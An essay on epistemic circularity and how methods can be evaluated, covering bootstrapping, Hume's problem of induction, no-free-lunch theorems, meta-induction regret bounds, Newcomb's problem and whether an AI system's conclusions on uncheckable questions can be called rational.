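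Suppose someone checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs by looking again, finds that 97% are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. They have trusted perception in accepting their premises, although the argument doesn't simply assume its conclusion, since the reliability of perception isn't one of those premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity, which means supporting the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source.

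He nevertheless maintained that such an argument can justify its conclusion. On many theories of knowledge, including Goldman's, a person who sees a tree can be justified in believing that it is there without a justified opinion about perception in general. The 97% figure can therefore be justified first and then support the conclusion. Requiring a justified opinion about perception would lead to a regress. If seeing the tree isn't enough without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then the two together shouldn't be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable.

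An epistemically circular argument can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, since they won't accept its premises. It may still help someone who relies on perception and wonders whether they have good reason to.

Alston thought that circularity ruled out only what he called fully reflective justification, in which a person has argued for every premise they use at any stage. Someone who seeks this for the reliability of perception must defend their perceptual beliefs, then the principle that such beliefs are justified, then the reliability of perception again. Alston concluded that no belief can have fully reflective justification. He didn't think this supported scepticism, because a belief can be justified even if nobody has defended everything it depends on.

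This is a good answer to someone who says that circularity makes knowledge impossible, but it doesn't help much with choosing a method. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that one could say the same about gazing into a crystal ball. If crystal balls are reliable, a gazer can use their record to show it. The same argument can be made for any method, so it doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

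### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used a similar problem to attack reliabilism. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the example in steps. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. Each day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

- The gauge reads "full".
- The tank is full.
- The gauge's reading therefore matches the contents of the tank.

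The reading differs from day to day, but she always concludes that it matches the level in the tank. After many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

According to the simplest form of reliabilism, every step in Roxanne's reasoning is justified. Her belief about the reading is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her belief about the tank is justified because the gauge is reliable. The third belief follows from the other two, and inferring a general pattern from many cases is also a reliable process. Vogel thought that Roxanne had plainly learned nothing about her gauge, so he concluded that reliabilism was false.

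A reliabilist might object to drawing a general conclusion from many days of readings. Titelbaum answers with a version that doesn't need that step. If Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can "prove" after a single reading that it is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects reliabilism and any other theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know the source is reliable. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, describes Cohen's example of a father and son shopping for a red table. They find one that looks red, but the son worries that it might be white under red lights. Without looking at the lights, the father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it isn't a white table under red lights.

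Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, but that requirement is the first premise of the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve therefore argued that we have to choose between easy knowledge and scepticism, and he preferred easy knowledge.

Peter Markie and James Pryor tried to reduce the drawbacks of that choice by suggesting that an epistemically circular argument may justify its conclusion, and that its only flaw may be that it fails to persuade people who doubt the conclusion. This fits the furniture shop, where the son has raised a doubt that his father's reply doesn't address. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't explain Roxanne's case, because nobody there doubts the gauge.

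Crispin Wright, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, proposed that people are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without any evidence for them, because they can't inquire into anything without taking something for granted. On this view, Roxanne needs evidence that her gauge is reliable but not that her eyesight is, which seems right. Duncan Pritchard objected that Wright had shown only that trusting perception is practical. A sceptic can agree that we would be paralysed if we didn't trust perception and still deny that we have any reason to think it accurate.

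### Tests that a method could fail

Titelbaum locates Roxanne's mistake in her test, which the gauge had no chance of failing. He calls a procedure a "no-lose investigation" of a claim if it meets three conditions:

1. Before the investigation, the person has no justification for the claim.
2. They know that the investigation won't give them justification for denying it.
3. They know that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

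He thinks no correct theory of justification would allow this, because an investigation that can't count against a claim can't support it either. In his example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his real conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king knew before hearing them that they would sound the same whether or not they were true.

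We can also describe the fault with probabilities. Suppose Roxanne starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the gauge is reliable. She buys a dipstick to check it. Suppose also that a reliable gauge would always match the dipstick, and a broken one would match it by luck one time in five. One match raises the probability that the gauge is reliable to 83%, and three matches raise it to 99%. Her original procedure produces a "match" every time, whether or not the gauge works, so the probability should stay at 50% however often she repeats it.

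Vogel had considered this diagnosis and rejected it, because the process by which people know they are conscious can never give the answer "no" but is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his first condition, because nobody can wonder whether they are conscious without having justification to believe that they are.

Most people assume that anything that follows from our justified beliefs is also justified. Titelbaum argues that non-sceptics who keep this principle and ban no-lose investigations seem to have two options. They can accept free entitlements like Wright's, or hold that people who lack justification for a claim are always in a position to notice that they lack it. Reliabilists will find the second option hard to accept, because Roxanne's experience would be the same if the gauge were broken and her beliefs about the tank were unjustified.

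A method can fail a test that relies on the method itself. Suppose a cook weighs some apples and some flour separately, getting 300 and 400 grams, and then weighs them together. The scale passes the test if it now reads 700 grams, the sum of the first two readings. A scale that added 100 grams to every weight would fail, since it would read 400, 500 and 800 grams. But a scale that doubled every weight would still pass, because its readings of 600, 800 and 1,400 grams add up.

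The philosopher Clark Glymour defended tests of this kind in science. He allowed researchers to use a theory to interpret the evidence for it, provided that the evidence could still have counted against the theory. Douven and Kelp's *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) draws on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to defend reliabilism, and argues that modest restrictions on bootstrapping can answer the objection from easy knowledge. The cook's procedure shows why a complete ban on bootstrapping would be excessive.

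The two faulty scales also illustrate a dispute about perception. Some philosophers think that a person knows something only if they wouldn't have believed it if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. Goldman suggested that if our eyesight were unreliable, it would probably go wrong at random, and we would notice because our beliefs would contradict one another. But we might never notice a systematic error, like that of the scale that doubles everything.

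Sensitivity seems too strict a condition on all knowledge, since Vogel and others have described ordinary predictions that people appear to know are true even though their beliefs are not sensitive. Melchior argues that sensitivity is necessary for checking something but not for knowing it. This would let reliabilists say that Roxanne knows her tank is full but has not checked her gauge, and the check is what matters to anyone evaluating a method.

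### Hume's problem

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't show induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, to be reliable without already relying on it. When we expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it always has, we assume that the future will resemble the past. We can't prove this by logic alone, because supposing that the course of nature will change involves no contradiction. The future has resembled the past so far, but to conclude that it will go on doing so is to use induction again.

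Alston's reply to circularity applies here too. If induction is in fact reliable, on Goldman's theory its past success can justify believing that it will keep working. Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called arguments of this kind "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

The main difficulty is again that someone can defend a bad method with the same argument. A counter-inductivist expects past patterns to reverse. If someone points out that this policy has always failed, the counter-inductivist can answer that it is therefore likely to succeed next time. Induction and counter-induction are each justified by their own standard, so these arguments give an undecided person no reason to choose one over the other.

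### No free lunch

The problem has a mathematical version in machine learning. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved "no-free-lunch" theorems about algorithms that learn from examples. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the result for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Every classifier performs equally well when performance is averaged over all possible distributions of cases.

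Suppose a learner has seen eight cases, all with the answer "yes", and must predict four more. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label those four. An inductive learner predicts "yes" for all of them, and a counter-inductive learner predicts "no".

| Unseen cases whose answer is "yes" | Number of labelings | Inductive learner's correct answers | Counter-inductive learner's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
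| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 2 | 2 |

Any other set of predictions also averages two correct answers, because each unseen case is "yes" in eight of the labelings and "no" in the other eight.

This doesn't show that induction and counter-induction are equally good in our world. Giving the 16 labelings equal weight amounts to assuming that the unseen cases are like fair coin tosses, so the first eight answers carry no information about them. *Statistical Learning Theory* accepts that learning is impossible under such conditions and concludes that we have to exclude them.

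Other weightings favour induction. Suppose we give equal weight to each possible number of "yes" answers among the twelve cases, from 0 to 12, and divide that weight equally among the labelings with that number. After eight "yes" answers, each of the four unseen cases has a 90% probability of being "yes", so the inductive learner can expect 3.6 correct answers and the counter-inductive learner 0.4. But a sceptic will ask why we should use this weighting, and we can't justify it by past experience without relying on induction.

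Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald answered the theorems in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that they wanted to show how learning theory can offer general guarantees when no algorithm is best everywhere. They distinguished two ways of describing a learning algorithm. If we describe it as taking in only data, it has some fixed preferences built in and the no-free-lunch theorems apply. If we describe it as also taking in a model class, the set of rules it may choose from, we can prove that it does well relative to whatever class we supply.

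For example, suppose a class contains 1,000 rules for classifying patients, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest errors on 3,000 randomly chosen patients. By a standard inequality, the probability that any rule's error rate on these patients differs by more than 5 percentage points from its rate in the whole population is at most

2 × 1,000 × e^(−2 × 3,000 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.0006.

The chosen rule will therefore almost certainly be within 10 points of the best rule in the class. If every rule in the class is poor, the algorithm will choose a poor one.

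The guarantee is still useful if none of the rules is accurate, because the researchers will probably find out. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), a companion paper, uses the abbreviation "wysiwyg" (what you see is what you get) to mean that error rates on the sample are close to the true ones. If the best of the 1,000 rules gets 30% of the sample wrong, the researchers should try another class. The paper calls this justification pragmatic rather than epistemic, since it provides a good indication of how accurate the predictions are but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

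Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer explains why the theorems don't make learning theory pointless, but it doesn't solve Hume's problem. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained that the theory gives no guidance on choosing a class. The guarantee also assumes that future patients will come from the same population as the sample, which is a version of the assumption Hume asked us to justify.

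### Optimal but perhaps not reliable

In *Hume's Problem Solved*, Gerhard Schurz agrees with Hume that nobody can show induction to be reliable without circular reasoning. He argues that we can still show one way of predicting to be optimal, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any other method available to us.

Schurz proposes meta-induction, which applies induction to methods instead of events. Suppose a forecaster has ten methods for predicting the weather, including a scientific model, an astrologer and a crystal ball. The forecaster records each method's success and predicts a weighted average of their forecasts, giving more weight to the methods with better records.

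Mathematicians who study prediction with expert advice had already proved how well such a strategy performs. In one standard version, each forecast gets a loss between 0 and 1, and the loss from an average of several forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses. A method with a total loss of *L* so far has the weight e^(−*ηL*), where *η* determines how quickly the forecaster turns away from unsuccessful methods. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, a suitable choice of *η* guarantees that

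forecaster's total loss − best method's total loss ≤ √(*n* ln *m* / 2).

The left-hand side is the forecaster's regret. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, it is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. After 100,000 rounds, it is at most 0.0034 per round.

The proof uses the sum of all the weights, which starts at *m*. In each round, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8) times its previous size, where *ℓ* is the forecaster's loss in that round, so the sum falls quickly if the forecaster loses a lot. But the sum is always at least the weight of the best method, which stays high if that method has lost little. Together, these limits imply that the regret is at most (ln *m*)/*η* + *ηn*/8, and setting *η* to √(8 ln *m* / *n*) gives the bound above.

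None of these steps requires any assumption about the weather. The bound holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, or if a demon chooses each day's weather to spoil the forecasts. If the astrologer starts to do better than the scientific model, the forecaster will gradually shift weight to the astrologer.

Schurz then adds the empirical premise that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals. Anyone using meta-induction should therefore favour them now. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle because a mathematical proof justifies using meta-induction, without relying on the past success of induction.

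This is also compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, since a meta-inductive learner does no better than any other when we average over all possible futures. The inductive learner in the table gets every answer wrong in one future, and would keep doing so for as long as such a future continued. But over enough rounds, a meta-inductive learner with access to a successful rival can't fall far behind that rival in any future.

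The most obvious limitation, which Schurz accepts, is that an optimal method may not be reliable. If all ten methods are useless, the forecaster will do only about as well as the best of them. A clinic that needs diagnoses to be right 95% of the time can't infer from the bound that any method will be that accurate.

The bound also depends on having a limited number of rivals. If the pool contained a rival for every possible sequence of *n* yes-or-no answers, one of them would be perfect by luck, but *m* would be 2ⁿ, and the bound would stay at 0.59 per round however long the forecaster continued. If the loss is the distance from the truth, someone who says "50%" every time loses only 0.5 per round.

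Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that averages over all computable predictors, extends the guarantee to infinitely many rivals. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a regret bound for it that holds for every sequence of observations. The bound is weaker against rivals that contain more information about the sequence, so the lucky guesser no longer prevents a guarantee against simpler rivals. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so no one can actually use it.

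The forecaster also has to learn after each round how well every method did, and there have to be many rounds. With ten methods and one round, the bound is 1.07, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. Someone making a single important prediction can only appeal to the methods' records on earlier questions, and the bound doesn't ensure that the best method so far will be the best next time. Schurz's argument is therefore better suited to a policy for many predictions than to any one of them.

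The guarantee can fail when choices can't be averaged. Suppose a forecaster must say "rain" or "no rain" by a fixed rule, and the weather turns out the opposite way on each of 1,000 days. The forecaster is wrong every time, but at least one of "always rain" and "always no rain" would have been right on 500 days or more. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) similarly constructs, for any given agent, a decision problem on which that agent must have high regret. Forecasters can restore the guarantee on average by choosing at random, as long as the weather doesn't depend on the random choice.

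The same paper questions whether low regret is always desirable. In one of its examples, an agent's reward and regret both rise with a probability *p* that the agent controls. The regret is *p*²/4, so an agent that minimises regret will set *p* to zero and receive the smallest possible reward. This happens because regret depends partly on the value of the options an agent didn't take. Regret also compares methods on the events that occurred, although a different method might have changed those events. This is unlikely to matter for weather forecasts, but it could matter for an investor whose trades move prices, and it complicates the use of track records to support decision theories.

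Finally, the forecaster has to remember the records and follow the proof. On Alston's account, memory and deductive reasoning are probably basic sources too, so Schurz's argument is addressed to someone who already trusts them. It may answer Hume's question about induction, but it doesn't answer a Pyrrhonist, who doubts everything.

### Evaluation without a final proof

If every evaluation takes something for granted, an evaluator can still state that assumption. Suppose F disagreed with biopsies on 2% of the photographs. If the biopsies are wrong in at most 1% of cases, F's real error rate is between 1% and 3%. Someone who doubts the biopsies can accept this conditional evaluation without accepting that F is reliable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees are also conditional, but they depend on a model class instead of biopsies.

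Comparing two methods can sometimes show that they make errors even when the evaluator doesn't know any of the correct answers. If two systems give different diagnoses for 20% of patients, at least one of them is wrong about each of those patients. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%, so one of them must be wrong at least 10% of the time. The evaluator would need feedback on which diagnoses were correct to find out which system is worse.

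Agreement is harder to interpret. If two methods for answering yes-or-no questions are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, they will be right in 94% of the cases where they agree (0.64/0.68). If they always make the same errors, they will be right in only 80% of those cases, the same as either method alone. When one AI system grades another that learned from the same data, their errors may be closer to identical than to independent.

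Evaluators therefore look for sources that are unlikely to share a fault. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that if microscopes that work by different physical processes all show the same tiny structure in a cell, we have good reason to believe it exists, because it would be a strange coincidence for them all to produce the same illusion. *Testing Inference to the Best Explanation* (Douven, 2002) combines Hacking's argument with Glymour's account of testing. Douven claims that researchers can use the two together to test whether we should infer that the best explanation is true, without begging the question against philosophers who reject such inferences.

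We have to rely on other sources to find out whether two sources are independent. Roxanne's dipstick doesn't depend on the gauge's wiring, but she reads both with the same eyes. If she doubted her eyesight, she could ask a passenger to read the dipstick aloud, but she would then be relying on her hearing and the passenger's honesty. She could test those too, but she could never test all her sources at once.

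## Can decision theories be ranked by their results?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing actions, given what a person believes and wants. It seems easier to evaluate than a method for answering questions, because the evaluator doesn't need an independent source of correct answers. If everyone wants only money, an evaluator could let people follow different theories and rank the theories by how much their followers win. Philosophers have argued about this idea since the 1970s, mainly through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

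### Newcomb's problem as a test

A player sees two boxes: a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to two-box. The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The player knows all this.

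If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxers receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. One-boxers earn more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that is the best evidence that they will get what they want. That action is one-boxing, which is strong evidence that the opaque box contains a million dollars. According to causal decision theory, people should choose the action that does most to bring about what they want. That action is two-boxing, because the player can no longer change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000.

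One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers do better on average, so causal decision theory seems to recommend an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, says this is probably the most popular argument for one-boxing.

The philosopher David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get a million. The opaque box is already empty when a typical two-boxer arrives, so she would get nothing by taking only that box. Lewis agreed with Allan Gibbard and William Harper that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich.

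### Which comparison measures performance?

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Erica thinks it is fair to compare the average winnings of people who face the same choice, meaning they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Chloe objects that the predictor puts more money in front of Erica. Chloe wants to compare how the two choices would do over the same long run of games.

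With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the averages are as follows.

| | In the games a one-boxer faces | In the games a two-boxer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Average from one-boxing | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Average from two-boxing | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Both contestants can accept all four figures. Erica compares $990,000 with $11,000, while Chloe compares the figures within a column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. An evaluator has to decide whether to count the contents of the opaque box as part of a player's performance or as part of the circumstances. The two theories disagree about this, so the evaluator has to assume part of the answer in order to score them.

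The ranking of methods A and B also depended on the mix of cases, but an evaluator could test both on the same claims. In Newcomb's problem, the mix of full and empty boxes depends on the choice the predictor expects.

Erica accepts that a richer player can be less rational than a poorer one. In an earlier game with two transparent boxes, Fred saw a million dollars in the left box, took only that box and left $1,000 behind. Erica's left box was empty, so she ended up poorer than Fred, but she agrees that he chose badly. She says the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence. Both contestants therefore exclude some comparisons, but they disagree about which ones.

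Chloe's comparison has a problem too. In another game, the contestants choose between a black door and a white door, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects them not to choose. Someone who always chooses black wins $20 on average, but would have won $80 by choosing white in the same games. Someone who always chooses white would likewise have won more by choosing black, so both choices fail Chloe's test. She eventually concludes that the wealth a person creates in the long run is a sign of rationality, rather than the wealth they have.

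In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supports two-boxers with an analogy. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to one-box while green-eyed people two-box. The blue-eyed players get rich because of their eyes, even though they give up $1,000 in every game. Wells thinks a predictor who scans players' brains gives one-boxers the same kind of unearned advantage.

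An evidentialist can reply that players who know their eye colour learn nothing from their choice about what is in the box, so evidential decision theory also tells them to take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, however, the choice is evidence about what is in the box. A causalist will answer that the choice can be evidence about the contents without influencing them, so the original disagreement remains.

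Lewis had hoped to show that any theory of rational choice could leave its followers poorer, as his own did. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. But no such predictor is possible. If one-boxing were irrational, the predictor would leave the million for people it expected to one-box, so one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million and therefore rational. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is irrational. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational after all. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, in which each side could consistently keep its own view of what the one-boxers' wealth proves.

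Ahmed tries to settle the dispute by arguing that two-boxers do have an opportunity to get rich. In his example, Jones can press a button marked M, which pays nothing, or one marked O, which pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain detects a pattern that always appears shortly before he decides to press M. If it appears, a man called Black reprograms the machine so that both buttons pay an extra million. The pattern doesn't appear, and Jones presses O. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody was stopping him, but no opportunity to press M without getting a million, because Black was ready to prevent that. He concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get a million.

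The argument borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's examples, in which Black's readiness to intervene deprives Jones of an option even though Black never has to act. Ahmed claims only that people who accept this about the examples can't excuse two-boxers by saying they lacked opportunities. He recognises that a two-boxer could also object that Jones had no opportunity to press M once the pattern had failed to appear.

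### Comparing theories on fair problems

An evaluator might try to avoid the dispute by comparing theories only on fair problems. One proposal is that a problem is fair if the payoffs depend only on what people do or would do, not on how they reason. This excludes a predictor that pays people for believing in causal decision theory, but allows Newcomb's predictor, which leaves the million for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. The two-boxer in the online dialogue *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* would still complain that the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions.

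This definition of fairness also allows a version of the game in which players can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Wells points out that evidentialists would take both boxes after looking, whatever they saw, so they would pay to avoid looking. With a 99% accurate predictor, they would pay up to $979,000. The richest players would be those who looked and still took only the opaque box, leaving behind $1,000 they could see. Wells calls the theory that recommends this "insane". Anyone who uses this definition and ranks theories by wealth has to rank that theory above both evidential and causal decision theory, at least in this game.

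Wells's own standard is equal opportunity, which requires the circumstances that players can't causally influence to be equally favourable, on average, for followers of each theory. This excludes Newcomb's problem, but Wells constructs a game that meets the standard and in which the theories still recommend different choices. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying seems pointless.

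A predictor has already guessed whether the player will pay. It turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and it expects the player not to pay. It turns the light off if the box contains the bill and it expects the player to pay. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. The player can look at the light or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is never wrong, an evidentialist calculates these expected winnings, leaving out the fee for not looking:

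| What the player has seen | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and the player pays, the predictor must have expected this. The box can't contain the bill, because the predictor would then have turned the light off. Paying therefore guarantees a gain of $3,000.

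An evidentialist who looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. She can foresee this and prefers to take the box for free, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 per game on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Since the coin gives both of them the same odds, Wells concludes that evidential decision theory gives bad advice.

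Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hadn't described any one decision problem in which evidentialists do worse. He identified four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argued that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Part of the objection, as Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is that the two players have different evidence when they decide whether to look, because they expect to follow different theories afterward. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box, so Ahmed's objection would make the comparison in Newcomb's problem unfair too.

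Weatherson gives an example of his own that avoids this objection. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then tries to guess how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and player's answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
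| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says "down" because she expects the demon to have predicted this and to guess correctly. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. Followers of a causal theory that Gallow has defended say "up" after both heads and tails. The demon can't infer the coin's result from their answers and guesses at random, so they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

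If the payoff of 400 were 50, the causalists' average would fall to 39.5 and the evidentialists would be richer. But the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when nobody can receive that payoff. Weatherson doesn't think his game refutes evidential decision theory. He argues that for almost any pair of theories, someone can construct one problem in which the first does better and another in which the second does. An evaluator who wants an overall winner therefore has to decide how much each problem counts, just as someone choosing between methods A and B has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

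### Winning isn't enough

In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), AI safety researchers Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni extend this criticism to ways of forming beliefs and making decisions in general. They had often heard people say that we should adopt whichever norms of rationality "win". They examine four possible meanings of "winning" or "performing well" and argue that none gives much guidance.

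One test of a decision theory is whether it avoids dominated strategies, which are certain to leave a person worse off than some alternative. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Arguments of this kind, called Dutch book arguments, are a common defense of the rules of probability. But someone who thinks the chance of rain is 10% and someone who thinks it is 90% can both avoid the sure loss. The arguments show that people should act as if they had some set of probabilities, but not which set or how they should make decisions.

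People can avoid sure losses without precise probabilities. Someone who thinks only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60% can use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to find which plans are permissible, and then choose one of them on other grounds.

One reader objected that nobody claims avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell people what to do. The reply, correctly, was that many people use such arguments to defend particular norms. Another reader asked whether a person with imprecise probabilities might still end up with a sure loss by choosing a new plan at every step. A defender of the essay conceded that this could happen and said the person must also rule out plans that look dominated from their earlier point of view. Some philosophers reject this added requirement to be consistent over time.

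A more serious reply was that we may be able to rank plans by their performance even when we can't rank single actions that way. Suppose a donor has no idea whether giving $1,000 to a cause would do more good than harm, and a forthcoming report is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. Giving $2,000 after an encouraging report and nothing after a discouraging one costs $1,000 on average, the same as giving $1,000 regardless. But it seems better, because the donor gives only when the evidence is more favourable. The essay's defenders answered that research has side effects of its own, so the example doesn't show that commissioning a report is better than going without one. And if the donor has only an imprecise estimate of the chance of an encouraging report, they can't be sure that the two plans cost the same on average. The reply still shows that imprecise beliefs don't make every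 plan equally permissible.

Performing well could also mean converging to good results in the long run. Researchers often judge learning strategies by how quickly their regret per round approaches zero. Like Schurz's meta-induction, these strategies need feedback and many attempts. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can observe only proxies for success, and that some mistakes are permanent.

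### Why a track record isn't enough

The most natural meaning of performing well is having succeeded in the past. Some people argue, for example, that forecasters who have beaten chance on difficult geopolitical questions can also trust their judgment about which actions will improve the distant future. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer with a regress argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. A method's past success is a reason to trust it in a new case only if whatever made it succeed is likely to be at work there too.
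2. Trusting the method therefore requires some belief, however vague, about why it succeeded.
3. If the only support for that belief is the track record of the method that produced it, the same question arises about that method.
4. To end the regress, people must accept some principle for a reason other than its past success.

Their example is the advice to trust one's gut. Most people have some idea why intuition might be a good guide to other people's character, but no comparable reason to expect it to predict share prices. Forecasters who rely on past frequencies also have to decide which past cases resemble the new one.

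Newcomb's problem shows how much the explanation of a record can matter. Suppose a green-eyed newcomer has watched 1,000 games and knows only that one-boxers usually left with a million. That record could have come from a predictor anticipating people's choices or from an observer rewarding blue eyes. In the second case, the newcomer would probably get nothing by copying the one-boxers.

The regress argument resembles Hume's problem, and Clifton and DiGiovanni cite the no-free-lunch theorems in support of it. Alston would reply that a belief about why a method worked can be justified even if nobody has defended it. This may stop the regress, but an evaluator with two explanations of the same record still needs a reason to prefer one. Track records remain important under the regress argument because they can eliminate explanations. For example, if intuition about character had failed as often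 as guessing, nobody would need to explain why it works.

### Intuitions and principles

Finally, Clifton and DiGiovanni consider the idea that a decision theory performs well if it recommends what intuitively seems right. People have told them that a theory must be wrong if it implies that we have no idea whether our attempts to do good will succeed. They reply that people who judge actions by their consequences can use intuitions as evidence about those consequences, but can't also count agreement with intuition as a separate test of a decision rule.

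This reply is less convincing than the regress argument because Clifton and DiGiovanni's alternative also depends on what seems right. They propose relying on principles that our "philosophical conscience can't deny", such as Occam's razor, fitting beliefs to the evidence, giving equal weight to symmetrical possibilities and deferring to people who know more. When such principles don't settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgment. They trust intuitions about principles more than intuitions about particular decisions, whereas Chisholm's particularists would do the reverse.

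One reader suggested that "winning" could be broad enough to include fitting the evidence and taking good advice. The reply was that this vagueness is part of the problem. Another reader defended the use of "winning" in Newcomb's problem by arguing that how a person chooses can affect which situations they face. Someone disposed to leave the visible $1,000 behind will usually find $1 million in the other box. A causal decision theorist can agree that having this disposition before the predictor makes its prediction would pay, but deny that leaving the $1,000 is rational once the boxes are in view.

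In the one substantive reply to Clifton and DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter proposed that Occam's razor is less a guide to which hypothesis to believe than a way to choose which plausible hypothesis will be easiest to disprove next. This would make the razor a practical tool, but Clifton and DiGiovanni say that practical justifications of it are circular, because its past success supports its future use only if we already prefer simple hypotheses. Schulte's defence of the razor in the particle example avoids this circularity because his proof doesn't rely on past success. But the physicists can't use the proof to work out how probable the particle is, which they would need to know to decide whether another experiment is worth its cost.

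## Must a method be open to evaluation before an AI's conclusion can be called rational?

If Schulte's particle exists, his physicists will eventually detect it and learn whether they were right. Some questions never get such an answer. Suppose an AI system reviews 5,000 studies of insect behaviour and nerves and concludes that bees can feel pain. The company that built it announces that this is the rational conclusion. Biologists can observe what bees do after an injury, but they have no agreed way to check whether the injury hurts.

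A critic might object to the company's announcement as follows:

1. To say that an AI's conclusion is rational is to say that its method is a good guide on questions of that kind.
2. Nobody should say this without evidence of the method's reliability on such questions.
3. For some questions, nobody can get such evidence.
4. So nobody should call an AI's conclusions on those questions rational.

The critic's argument is about what the company is entitled to say, not about whether the system is wrong about bees or reasons badly. The argument affects many people, since millions now use AI systems to help them interpret the world, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from researchers at Google.

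### Rational but wrong

"Rational" often describes how someone thinks rather than how often they are right. One standard is coherence, which requires a person's beliefs to fit together. Someone who assigns a probability of 70% to "bees feel pain" and 50% to "bees don't feel pain" is incoherent, and we can see this without knowing anything about bees. Coherence alone is a weak standard, because a conspiracy theory can be coherent.

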